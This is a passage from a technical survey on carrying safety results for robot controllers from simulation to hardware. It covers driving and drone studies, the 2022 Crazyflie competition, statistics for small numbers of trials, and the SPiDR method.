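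Repeated runs in the simulator were also almost identical, which can hide rare large errors. For one combination, the car strayed at most about 19 centimetres from its path in each of the five simulated runs. On the real car, the greatest distance averaged 33 centimetres and reached 55 in one run. The averages are hard to compare because the speeds differed, but a designer testing a 25-centimetre limit would have seen no violation in simulation.

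Controllers that need more computing time may transfer less well from simulation to hardware. Saeed and colleagues cite an experiment by Kong and colleagues on F1TENTH, a one-tenth-scale racing car, which compared two forms of model predictive control (MPC) with pure pursuit, a simple rule that steers towards a point further along the path. Pure pursuit performed best on the car, but the ranking in the simulator was different. Kong and colleagues attributed this to the time the MPC solvers took to compute each command. This was hardly a problem for the steering rules in the corridor, which needed less than half a millisecond on average.

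*Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026) tested a policy trained only in simulation. The policy used a camera to steer a small, slow vehicle around a cardboard obstacle two or three metres ahead. The vehicle avoided the obstacle in every real trial, though its path varied more from side to side than in simulation.

### A van and a Mini Cooper

In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) moved policies trained with SAC in CARLA to a full-size electric Ford van, without training on any real driving data. In CARLA, the policies had first used a perfect overhead map of their surroundings. On the van, software labelled the road, lane markings and vehicles in the front camera's image and projected them onto the ground to make a similar but cruder map. When the two kinds of map were compared in CARLA, the area that both marked as road was only 35% of the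 area that at least one marked as road, and the positions of vehicles hardly matched at all. Huang and colleagues therefore finished the training on the cruder maps.

They also changed the policy's commands. The same steering angle turns a long van less sharply than a short car, so the policy instead chooses a speed and a curvature $\kappa$ (one divided by the turning radius). Software converts the curvature into a steering angle for a vehicle with wheelbase $L$:

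$$\delta = \arctan(L\,\kappa)$$

The van has a wheelbase of 3.67 metres, so it has to turn its wheels 10.4 degrees to follow a curve with a radius of 20 metres. A car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres has to turn its wheels 7.7 degrees.

Huang and colleagues compared two policies whose rewards came from models that relate images to text. One reward used single images, while the other also used a larger model to examine several frames when a possible hazard appeared. Each policy had 20 trials per scenario. The policy with the multi-frame reward succeeded in 18 trials of following a car, 16 of passing an obstacle and 15 of handling a stop sign, compared with 14, 5 and 2 for the policy with the single-image reward. At the stop sign, a safety driver had to intervene in 4 trials with the multi-frame policy and 16 with the single-image policy.

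The road trials show that the better policy can operate a real van, but they can't be used to calculate a sim-to-real gap because the simulated and real tasks were different. In CARLA, the policy had completed only 8 of 30 test drives with the same crude maps, apparently a much worse result than on the road. But the simulated routes had dense traffic and traffic lights, and 13 of the 22 failures were red-light violations. The real scenarios were short and isolated, with speed capped at 15 km/h, and all took place on one day in one city. At that speed, a van that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 1.4 metres, compared with 16 metres from 50 km/h.

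Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, examined vehicle dynamics near the limits of a car's grip. Their learned controller performs a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins 180 degrees and drives off forwards. It had a reported success rate of 90% under its training conditions. Only 17% of 1,152 trials in the CARLA simulator, which varied the weather, starting conditions and timing, met their criteria. They then made two runs with a real Mini Cooper, at a low speed where the simulator predicted the turn could succeed.

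| Quantity | Successful simulated runs, average | Real run 1 | Real run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 181.6° | 179.3° | 170.7° |
| Peak turning rate | 150°/s | 40°/s | 128°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 17.0 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² |
| Peak roll angle | 0.25° | 2.6° | 1.9° |

Both real turns succeeded, but the forces did not match those in simulation. The simulated car generally drove faster, which would explain some of its extra acceleration. It leaned only about a tenth as much as the real car, although its greater sideways acceleration should have made it lean more. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. A manoeuvre could therefore pass a rollover test in this simulator but tip a real car. The researchers did not test the simulator's predictions of failure on a real car.

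*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also addresses vehicle dynamics. It transfers a reinforcement learning (RL) policy to a real autonomous vehicle by keeping the vehicle aligned with a virtual one, and reports only small deviations between the two.

The main studies covered the three possible sources of error as follows.

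| Study | Vehicle dynamics | Sensor images | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocco and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Saeed and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* | yes | yes | no |
| Huang and colleagues | yes | yes | slightly: a car to follow, a pedestrian at a crossing |
| Chandra Shekar and colleagues | yes | no | no |

The behaviour of other people is the hardest of the three to test, because a researcher can't safely put an unproven policy into ordinary traffic.

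### Validating the simulator itself

Developers can also check a simulator against past drives. For *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, including what the cameras would have seen if the car had taken a slightly different path. They ran the same driving policy in the simulator as on the road, and compared 138 events at intersections and 75 on curves. The correlation between simulated and real values was above 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the distance from the lane centre.

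A high correlation doesn't mean that the values are equal. A simulator that always added a metre to the distance between cars would have a perfect correlation and still be dangerously optimistic. Luo and colleagues therefore use the simulator to refine a real measurement instead of replacing it:

$$\hat\mu = \bar F_n - \beta\,(\bar G_n - \bar G_k)$$

Here $\bar F_n$ is the average real result over $n$ events, $\bar G_n$ is the average simulated result for the same events, and $\bar G_k$ is the average over $k$ further events that exist only in simulation. If the $n$ events had more room between cars in simulation than the $k$ further events, they were probably easier than usual, so the formula lowers the real average. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the correction. A constant simulation error of one metre cancels out because it appears in both simulated averages.

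With the best $\beta$, the variance of the estimate shrinks to a fraction

$$1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

of its original size, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At intersections, 781 extra simulated events made the 138 real ones as informative about the closest distance as 807 real events alone. On a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by less than 1%. The benefit therefore has to be measured for each robot and each score. Luo and colleagues also warn that their method estimates averages, while safety often depends on rare events.

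Replayed traffic can't react, so researchers score simulated traffic separately. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) introduced a public competition for this. As *UniMM* (2025) explains, a traffic model receives one second of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score depends on how likely the recorded behaviour is, given those 32 versions. If a real driver slowed down for a cyclist and almost none of the simulated drivers did, the model scores poorly.

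The score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines measures of motion, such as speed and acceleration, with distances to other road users, collisions, and whether vehicles stay on the road. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 on the 2024 version for SUMO, a widely used simulator with rule-based drivers. A high score shows that simulated traffic resembles ordinary recorded driving. It is weaker evidence about how people would react to a policy that drives unusually, because each recording contains only one reaction to one driver.

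A more direct check would compare crashes per kilometre in simulation and on the road for the same policy in similar traffic. None of the studies above makes this comparison. Crashes are rare, so a developer could instead count near misses, such as moments when two vehicles would collide within a second if neither changed course. But near-miss results differ even between simulations. In nuPlan's intersection scenes, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.43 between near misses in a simulation that takes less compute, where traffic follows fixed paths, and one where traffic reacts.

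A driverless taxi service on public roads must handle real vehicle dynamics, sensor images and people together. Waymo, which runs such a service in several US cities, reports from its own comparison that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred the cars from its freeways. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that they had repeatedly entered construction zones, and that one had tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted, so these incidents would not appear in its crash rate. MetaDrive's safety cost would miss them too, because it counts only contact and would be zero for a car that drove through a closed work zone without touching anything.

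## The 2022 competition that flew simulated solutions on real drones

A small drone in an indoor arena is much easier to compare with its simulator than a car in traffic. In 2022, the laboratory behind safe-control-gym made that comparison with other people's controllers, in a competition at the IROS robotics conference. Teams developed their controllers in the simulator, and the organisers flew the finalists' entries on a real Crazyflie drone in Toronto. According to the organisers' competition page, 36 teams registered and 9 took part in the final phase. This appears to be the most thorough published check of safe-control-gym against hardware.

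### The task and the scoring

In the task described by Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues (2023) in *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition*, the Crazyflie had to fly through a series of gates in a fixed order without hitting anything, then reach a target position and hold it. Its mass and inertia could differ from their nominal values, disturbances such as wind acted on it, and the gates stood slightly away from their stated positions. According to the competition instructions on ecosyste.ms, the controller received a gate's exact position only when the drone was within 0.45 metres of it. At 2 metres per second, that leaves less than a quarter of a second to correct the course, or about seven commands at the competition's rate of 30 per second.

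The competition had four simulated levels and one on hardware.

| Level | Mass and inertia | Gate and obstacle positions | New random values in each trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nominal | as stated | no |
| 1 | random | as stated | no |
| 2 | random | random errors | no |
| 3 | random | random errors | yes |
| Hardware | those of the real drone | deliberate errors | no |

On level 2, a controller could learn the gate positions in one trial and use them in the next, but on level 3 the positions changed every trial.

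Each level had two rankings. The safety and performance ranking used only the last trial. A single collision or constraint violation disqualified that trial, and the fastest of the remaining teams won. The efficiency ranking added up the flight time of all trials and the computing time spent on learning. In each ranking, the top three teams earned 20, 10 and 5 points. An earlier scoring plan had treated collisions as failures but only deducted points for other violations, so a drone could have offset the deduction for leaving its permitted area by flying fast.

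### Real firmware inside the simulator

A real Crazyflie's onboard software, or firmware, turns high-level commands into motor commands and can change them along the way. The organisers wrote an extension, pycffirmware, that runs the same code inside the simulator. The teams' controllers sent it targets for position, velocity, acceleration and heading. The firmware's Mellinger controller then computed the motor commands, which safe-control-gym converted into thrust.

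Teams could use only commands that the organisers had already checked in simulation, so the same controller code ran unchanged on the drone. In the arena, a motion-capture system measured the drone's position and, before each flight, the position of every obstacle, which removed most of the sensing problem. By contrast, *MonoRace* (2026) describes a racing drone that must estimate its position from one camera and an inertial sensor, which adds errors that the 2022 competition left out.

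To validate the setup, the organisers flew seven test controllers 30 times each, on paths from under 2 metres to over 10 metres long. The simulated and real paths differed by less than 5 centimetres on average. That is a good match, but there may still have been large errors at single moments, and these controllers were not designed to win a race.

Running the real firmware doesn't guarantee that a simulator will match the real drone closely. Schuck and colleagues later had the same controller fly a circle on a real Crazyflie 2.1 and in several simulators. At nine seconds per lap, the position error between simulation and reality was 104 millimetres for CrazySim, 47 for PyBullet-drones and 18 for their own Crazyflow. CrazySim also runs the real firmware, while Crazyflow only imitates it but has a more carefully measured model of the drone.

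### The three finalists

The top three teams all planned a smooth path through the gates and adjusted it when a gate's exact position became known. None used reinforcement learning (RL).

Team H², three engineers from Singapore, connected the gates with fifth-degree polynomial paths. If the drone fell behind, their controller slowed the schedule until the drone caught up. This avoids the problem with fixed schedules that Song and colleagues found in drone racing.

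Ekuflie, a team from the robotics software company Ekumen, used contouring control, the form of model predictive control (MPC) that Krinner and colleagues later improved for drone racing. If the solver failed, a slow path-following controller took over. In its own 100 simulated trials on level 3, the drone collided in 2%, it violated a constraint in 4%, and the solver had trouble in 6%.

The team from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) also used polynomials, but added a small neural network that estimated the error in the drone's mass from its height over time. A wrong mass mainly caused a constant height error, as in the earlier example of a drone 10% heavier than its controller assumes. The network was trained on logs from 16 simulated flights and usually produced a good estimate after 2 to 3 seconds of flight. It was the only learned component in the three solutions.

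The organisers then ran each solution ten times in simulation and ten times on the drone.

| Team | Flight time in the team's own simulations | Flight time on the real drone | Position error between simulation and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| H² | 11.1 s | about 11 s | similar to Ekuflie's |
| Ekuflie | 10 to 11.5 s | about 21 s | lowest: 0.21, 0.19 and 0.07 m along the three axes |
| USTC | 11.6 to 12.5 s (levels 2 and 3) | 15.9 s | much larger |

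Ekuflie had the lowest position error but the slowest flight. Its simulated flights in this comparison also appear to have lasted about 20 seconds, so the controller was probably a more cautious version than the one that did well on level 3. A close match between simulated and real paths therefore doesn't mean a controller kept its competition performance.

The position error also depends on timing. A drone that follows the simulated path exactly at 1 metre per second, but half a second late, is half a metre from its simulated position. USTC's drone lagged a few seconds behind its simulation, so its large error doesn't mean it flew closer to the obstacles. Each team completed its scored hardware flight without a violation, and Teetaert and colleagues judge that safety transferred well for all three. They don't give the number of collisions or violations in the ten repeated flights.

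### How the order changed

The table gives each team's points.

| Ranking | USTC | Ekuflie | H² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and performance, levels 0 and 1 (each) | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Safety and performance, levels 2 and 3 (each) | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Safety and performance, hardware | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Efficiency, all five levels together | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 85 | 115 | 150 |

H² won the competition because of its efficiency points. On safety and performance alone, it would have come last with 50 points, behind Ekuflie with 65 and USTC with 60.

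Spearman's rank correlation between simulation and hardware depends on $d_i$, the change in team $i$'s rank, and $n$, the number of teams:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

On level 3, the order for safety and performance was Ekuflie, H², USTC. On hardware, it was H², USTC, Ekuflie. Ekuflie fell two places and the others each rose one, so the squared changes add up to 6 and

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 6}{3\times 8} = -0.5$$

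The other three simulated levels give the same value. The total points from all four levels put Ekuflie first, USTC second and H² third, the reverse of the hardware order.

Three teams are too few to draw a general conclusion from this correlation. Three of the six possible finishing orders give a correlation of −0.5 or lower, so a random order would look at least this bad half the time. Even perfect agreement would happen by chance one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five teams. Each rank also came from a single trial.

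Rank correlation also doesn't account for how far apart the controllers were. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) proposes the mean maximum rank violation, which includes the size of these gaps. This measure takes, for each controller, the largest real performance difference from any controller that the simulator wrongly ranked above or below it, and then averages these differences. Level 3 wrongly ranked Ekuflie ahead of H², which was about 10 seconds faster on hardware, and USTC, which was about 5 seconds faster. With flight time as the performance measure, the largest differences are 10 seconds for Ekuflie, 10 for H² and 5 for USTC. Their average is about 8 seconds, which is large given that the winner flew the course in 11 seconds.

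Simulators can do much better than this. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulated copy of a robot's workspace ranked three policies correctly on both tasks tested, but it underestimated their success rates.

### Unlimited computing time

Teetaert and colleagues attribute Ekuflie's fall to computing time. The simulator printed warnings about slow controllers but waited for each command, however long it took. On the drone, a controller had 33 milliseconds per command. A controller that needs 50 milliseconds and advances its plan by one step per command takes 15 seconds to fly a 10-second plan.

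Ekuflie's team thinks its optimisation most likely couldn't keep up on hardware, so its controller fell back on a more conservative approach. The team adds that radio delays may have contributed. Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues later reported in *Advancing Reproducibility, Benchmarks, and Education with Remote Sim2real* (2024) that USTC's controller couldn't run in real time either. The polynomials H² used needed little computation.

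The organisers didn't report rerunning the simulations with a time limit, so the competition doesn't prove this explanation. But Dao and colleagues later showed in simulation that solver delays alone can make a quadrotor lose control. In *Strategizing at Speed* (2026), real drone races followed the same trends as simulations that included computing delays, and a planner that computed too slowly did badly in both. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026), which competition organiser Panerati wrote with Sajjadi and colleagues, attributes the sim-to-real gap partly to poor integration of software and hardware, which better physics models can't fix.

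MPC can run fast enough for a Crazyflie. In *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025), Zhao, Schlüter and colleagues ran an improved contouring controller 90 times per second on a desktop computer that sent commands to the drone. Their other controller, an MPC that learns from previous laps, ran 30 times per second. Its average computing time ranged from 12 to 72 milliseconds, depending on how far ahead it planned and how many recorded states it used, so the researchers chose settings that kept it fast enough. A time limit in the 2022 simulator would have pushed Ekuflie to do the same before the hardware round.

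### Why the finalists learned so little

The organisers had hoped to compare control methods with reinforcement learning. In a survey after the competition, participants rated its relevance to robotics at 4.5 out of 5, but its relevance to learning at 3.1. The survey's percentages are all multiples of one ninth, so probably only nine people replied.

Some participants explained the low rating. One wrote that the scenarios weren't varied enough to require learning, and that the scoring penalised teams for spending time on it. Using one practice flight before the scored flight would roughly double a controller's flight time in the efficiency ranking, even without counting computing time. Another participant thought adaptive control might be enough to handle the disturbances.

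The fixed Mellinger controller also left little to learn. It determined how the motors responded, so Ekuflie did not try to learn the error in its model of the drone. The absence of RL on the podium is therefore weak evidence of how well RL policies would have transferred. A competition meant to test RL policies would need to allow free practice before scoring and give controllers more direct access to the motors.

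### Races on university courses

The laboratory used the same software for a graduate course in Toronto in early 2023. The task was easier because all gates had the same height and the students knew their exact positions. The obstacles could still be up to 20 centimetres from their stated coordinates along each horizontal axis. The students had two weeks to develop a path planner in simulation and learned the order of the gates only on the day of the flights. All eight teams completed the task on the real drone within three attempts.

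The organisers then flew five of the teams' solutions five times each. The average error between simulation and hardware was about 9 centimetres, and the average maximum error was about 31 centimetres. The gap grew as students tried faster flights, and some fast, aggressive paths that had succeeded in simulation crashed the real drone. Teetaert and colleagues don't say how many. These crashes are more worrying for safety than the change of order at IROS, because dangerous flights had succeeded in simulation.

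Schuck and colleagues also found that error increased with speed. When they shortened the lap time on their circle from 9 to 3.5 seconds, the position error rose from 47 to 122 millimetres for PyBullet-drones and from 18 to 60 millimetres for Crazyflow. A simulator accurate enough for slow flights may therefore be too inaccurate at the speeds needed to win races.

A course at the Technical University of Munich has continued the competition since 2023. LSY Lab, which runs the course, still used the competition version of safe-control-gym with pycffirmware in its 2024 instructions, *Autonomous Drone Racing Project Course*. The course now runs on Crazyflow. LSY Lab's *Overview* lists a harder level 3, in which the whole track changes and the controller must plan its path during the flight. The gate openings are 40 centimetres wide, so a drone aiming for the centre has less than 20 centimetres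 to spare on either side. A sideways error as large as the average maximum error in Toronto would make the drone hit the frame.

Students can use any method, but LSY Lab's *The Drone Racing Project* warns that RL policies can be difficult to transfer and advises testing them on the real drone early. The course also has an online leaderboard for simulated flights, which doesn't count towards the grade. According to LSY Lab's *Online Competition*, it ranks each team's fastest controller that succeeds in at least 50% of trials. A controller that finishes in 6 seconds but crashes in half its flights would rank above one that always finishes in 7. Under the 2022 rules, any crash in the scored flight would have disqualified the faster one.

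## How often results are checked on hardware

No one seems to have counted how many safe control results get a hardware test like the one in Toronto. The published counts cover related questions, such as what kinds of experiments researchers run and how many papers release code.

### The counts that exist

Brunke and colleagues sorted the experiments in the papers they reviewed into abstract numerical examples, robot simulations and tests on real robots. Papers on certifying a learned controller, for instance with a safety filter, had the largest share of real-robot tests, but most of their experiments were still simulated. The reviewers describe these trends in the text without giving percentages. They also judge that much of the work on constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) remained confined to "rather naive simulated tasks". One reason may be that a safety filter requires a model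 of a particular robot, while a CMDP requires only a simulator that outputs a cost.

Code release is easier to count than hardware testing. Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, searched the papers of one leading conference in each of three fields. In 2021, more than 60% of the machine learning papers came with code, compared with almost 5% in robotics and 2.6% in control. The automatic search looked mainly for GitHub links, so it probably missed some code. These figures are a poor guide to how often results are tested on robots, since robotics puts more weight on hardware experiments than machine learning does but releases far less code.

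The share of papers with code at the machine learning conference rose by about 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2019, when the conference introduced a reproducibility checklist. The robotics and control conferences did not explicitly ask for code. If they asked authors whether they had tested on a physical robot, it would be easy to count the papers with hardware tests.

Six papers mentioned earlier, all from 2023 or later, tested a new method on tasks from at least one of the three general suites (safe-control-gym, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the Real-World RL suite). At least three of them also used a physical robot: the two safety filter papers by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, and the SOOPER paper by Wendl and colleagues. The other three are the OTP paper by Queeney and colleagues, the paper on Koopman barrier filters and the paper on monotone viability learning. This count excludes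 the papers that introduced the suites and the paper on the 2022 competition.

Three out of six papers reporting robot tests can't be taken as an estimate for the field. This report discusses the six because of what they show about constraints, disturbances and filters, and two of the three with robot tests come from the laboratory that built safe-control-gym, which has its own drones. None of the three repeated a benchmark task unchanged on hardware, so their robot tests are evidence about the methods more than about the benchmarks' scores. One combined results for a simulated cart-pole with flights of a drone, another trained new policies for a slower figure of eight, and the third tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled car, which is not in the Real-World RL suite.

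### Which suites lead to a real machine

Researchers can move a policy from Safe-control-gym to hardware through its competition version, which uses the Crazyflie firmware. Bullet-Safety-Gym has no software for running a policy on a real car or drone, and the Real-World RL suite also provides no way to run policies on hardware. To test a policy for the suite's two-legged walker on hardware, a researcher would first have to find a similar robot and then replace the walker model with a model of that robot.

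Some newer drone platforms support more of the steps from training to flight. *A General Infrastructure and Workflow for Quadrotor Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AirGym, a simulator that comes with an open drone design, the X152b, and the software to fly it. The table compares AirGym with the other suites. PX4 and ArduPilot are widely used open-source autopilots.

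| Platform | Real counterpart | Route to the machine | Hardware tests by its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe-control-gym | Crazyflie, for the quadrotors | real firmware, in the competition version | 2022 competition and a course |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | a small racing car and a Hummingbird drone, for two of its four bodies | none | none |
| Real-World RL suite | no particular machine | none | none |
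| MuJoCo-Drones-Gym | Crazyflie | suggested randomisation ranges | none yet |
| aerial-autonomy-stack | drones with PX4 or ArduPilot | same software in simulation and on board | onboard computer, no outdoor flights yet |
| Aerial Gym | research quadrotors | trained network runs on the drone | flights |
| AirGym | X152b | matching simulator, flight controller and onboard software | flights indoors and outdoors |

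The new platform MuJoCo-Drones-Gym closely models a real drone, the Crazyflie, but Tayal leaves experiments on transferring policies to the real drone for future work. Tayal recommends varying the drone's mass by up to 20% and delaying commands by up to 50 milliseconds during training. The paper describes such ranges as working well in practice, which presumably means in simulation.

Panerati and colleagues' aerial-autonomy-stack provides an intermediate step. A workstation simulates the drone and its surroundings and sends camera images to a physical onboard computer, which calculates the response. This shows whether the software runs fast enough on the real processor, and whether heat forces the processor to slow down, without putting a drone at risk. Such a test could have revealed the slow controllers in the 2022 competition before anyone flew them, but it can't reveal errors in the simulated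 aerodynamics.

### Flights with Aerial Gym and AirGym

Kulkarni and colleagues used Aerial Gym to train a small neural network that sets the thrust of each motor. They repeated the training with five random seeds and flew all five policies on a quadrotor without further training. The average position error was 9 centimetres. Flying only the best policy would not have shown whether the training method transfers reliably or that policy worked by chance.

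The flights also differed from the simulation in their motor commands, which settled at the same value for all four motors in simulation but stayed different on the real drone. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the drone's weight was unevenly distributed or that its motors were not identical. Another policy, trained for 142 minutes on simulated depth images, steered a drone through a cluttered corridor at an average of 1.5 metres per second. The paper gives no success rate for the corridor.

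AirGym builds on an early version of Aerial Gym. Huang and colleagues describe Aerial Gym as a benchmark for algorithms that was not aimed at real-world transfer, although Kulkarni and colleagues' flights show that it can serve both purposes. AirGym's main addition is a close copy of PX4's control code inside the simulator, so a policy trains with the same inner control loops it will use on the drone. On the X152b, conventional control handles take-off and hovering before the policy takes over.

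Huang and colleagues flew a figure of eight without motion-capture cameras, using the drone's own camera and motion sensor to estimate its position.

| Condition | Success at 1.6 m/s | Success at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 100% | 83% |
| Outdoors, no wind | 100% | 83% |
| Outdoors, dim light | 100% | 83% |
| Outdoors, moderate breeze | 33% | 33% |
| Same breeze, trained with random outside forces | 67% | not given |

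In the breeze, the drone could fall behind a target that kept moving on a fixed schedule. The policy then faced situations that had not occurred in training, and in severe cases the drone crashed.

Huang and colleagues don't give the number of flights, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, so there were probably six per condition. If so, training with random forces raised the number of successes from two to four. If the forces made no difference, randomly splitting the six successes between the two sets of flights would give a gap at least this large 57% of the time. The improvement is plausible because the policy was trained against similar disturbances, but the flights are weak evidence for it.

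In another test, the drone dodged balls and foam cubes, thrown from 6 metres away at 10 to 15 metres per second, in over 90% of more than 20 trials. The paper also reports tests of 100 episodes each, apparently in simulation. In these, policies trained on balls at 6 to 8 metres per second avoided only 21% to 35% of balls at 10 metres per second. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The policies or the throws may have differed, so we can't tell from these results how well the simulator predicts dodging on the real drone.

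One outdoor test was also adapted to the simulator. The drone flew more than 20 metres through a small wood. Because the simulated wood had only trunks, the drone stayed about half a metre above the ground to keep branches and treetops out of the camera's view. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the flight did not test the policy on branches.

### Why most papers stop at the simulator

Aljalbout and colleagues list the cost of hardware, dependence on people and the difficulty of automation among the bottlenecks in collecting real-world data. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes the problem worse because its results vary between random seeds, so more policies need testing. Gronauer compared four constrained algorithms on four Drone tasks with four seeds each, which makes 64 policies, not counting those trained with settings that were discarded. Testing each policy 50 times would take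 3,200 flights. At five minutes each, including the reset and battery changes, they would take about 267 hours, or almost seven 40-hour weeks. Some of these policies exceeded their safety budgets in simulation, so the drone would probably need repairs too.

The work also takes expertise that has little to do with learning algorithms, and without that expertise a good policy could look bad. To estimate the drone's position outdoors, Huang and colleagues had to change the PX4 firmware because its correction of the motion sensor interfered with the software that combined the sensor's data with camera images. They also warn that setting the hover throttle wrong can leave the drone at the wrong height or make its altitude unstable.

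If journals required hardware tests, they would exclude researchers who don't have a robot, and results would be harder to repeat. When several methods are tested on the same drone, for example, the last one may fly with a worn propeller. Researchers can shuffle the order of the flights, but they then need more flights to average out such differences. Other laboratories can also rerun a simulated experiment if its code is public, whereas Zhou and colleagues note that code for one group's robot often doesn't transfer easily to another's. Simulation can also rule out some methods early, since a method that keeps breaking its limits in an easy simulation usually isn't worth testing on a real drone.

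Claims about a physical robot need to be tested on hardware. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), a workshop report, calls field testing "still the gold standard". It observes that engineers find faults in the field even after extensive simulation, and that the faults they find in simulation are often unlikely to occur in the field. The simulator's definition of success can also be wrong. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a robot inserts a part to the right depth and the simulator counts this as a success, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. *Physical AI* recommends checking the success criterion against physical outcomes, because running more simulated trials would only repeat the mistake.

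### How much a few real trials prove

Many of the hardware results described so far rest on 5 to 20 trials per controller. Even if all of them succeed, the true failure rate can be high. Suppose a controller fails with probability $p$ in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The exact 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is the failure rate at which a clean record would have a 2.5% chance:

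$$(1-p_{\max})^n = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1-0.025^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all without failure | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 368 | 1% |
| 3,688 | 0.1% |

The last two rows come from solving the equation for $n$. For a limit of 1%, $n$ must be at least $\ln 0.025/\ln 0.99 \approx 367.04$, which rounds up to 368 runs. At five minutes per run, these would take about 31 hours, and the 3,688 runs needed for a limit of 0.1% would take 307. A researcher who only wants an upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side, which lowers the required runs to 299 and 2,995. If one run fails, the upper limit of the two-sided interval reaches 1% only after 555 runs, instead of 368.

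The runs also have to be independent. Krinner and colleagues' racing drone never crashed in ten runs of three laps each. Ten runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 31% per run. Counting the 30 laps separately would give a limit of 12% per lap, but laps in the same run share a battery and a calibration, so the 30 laps contain less information than 30 separate flights.

Simulation can supply the trials that hardware testing lacks, but it leaves open how realistic they are. Yun and colleagues' simulated quadrotor stayed below its ceiling in all 10,000 trials, which puts an upper bound of about 0.04% on its failure rate. That bound applies only to the simulated quadrotor under the conditions sampled in the trials. A bound from real flights also applies only to the conditions tested, so 368 flights without a failure in still air are weak evidence of safety in a breeze,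 as the AirGym results suggest.

Testing one controller many times also doesn't show whether a benchmark ranks controllers correctly. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a measure for this, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between several policies' scores in simulation and on the real robot. A paper that flies only its own best policy provides one pair of scores, which isn't enough to calculate a correlation. Aljalbout and colleagues add that a low correlation is a problem even if the simulator's policies do well on the real robot on average, because engineers still have to check most changes on the robot.

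## Methods for carrying safety from simulation to hardware

Few laboratories can fly a new policy hundreds of times to find out whether it is safe. Four recent methods try to establish more about its safety beforehand, either by making the policy cautious where the simulator may be wrong or by testing the finished policy before it takes control. All four must work without knowing exactly how the robot differs from the simulator.

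### SPiDR: uncertainty as an extra cost

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) starts from domain randomisation with a budget on the policy's average cost over all the simulated variants. The average can hide dangerous variants. If half the variants produce a cost of 10 and half a cost of 40, the policy meets a budget of 25, but the real robot may behave like the variants that produce 40.

All the variants can also share an error. A proof by As and colleagues uses a robot that makes one choice and then stays forever in one of two states. One state gives both reward and cost, and the other gives neither. Suppose action A leads to the costly state 55% of the time in every variant, action B does so 50% of the time, and the budget allows 55%. The policy chooses A because it earns more. If the true chances are 60% for A and 55% for B, only B is safe, and no amount of training in these variants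 will reveal that.

The real cost of a policy $\pi$ has an upper bound:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\left[C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\right]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D(x,u)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the distance between a variant's predicted next states and the real ones, and $L$ is how sharply future cost can change with the state. When $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $D$ is $99L$, so small errors at each step can add up to a large difference in cost.

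Nobody can compute $D$ without data from the robot. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement among simulators. At every training step:

1. The policy chooses a command, and one simulated variant carries it out.
2. The software tries the same command from the same state in several other variants. Eight were enough in the tests.
3. It computes the variance $v$ of the predicted next states.
4. It adds $\lambda v$ to the cost of that step, where $\lambda$ sets how cautious the policy should be.

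Any algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) can then train on the inflated cost. If the penalty is at least as large as the true gap term, a policy that meets the budget in simulation also meets it on the robot. The variance provides such a penalty only if the real robot behaves much like the variants. If no variant includes ground effect, for example, the disagreement among them doesn't measure the error that ground effect causes.

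As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, running five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1. The car had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The Go1 had to follow speed commands while keeping its joints out of the outermost quarter of their range. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met the safety budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both robots, while SPiDR stayed within it on both. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car, because the policy trained with plain domain randomisation often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost about the same amount of reward when moved from simulation to hardware.

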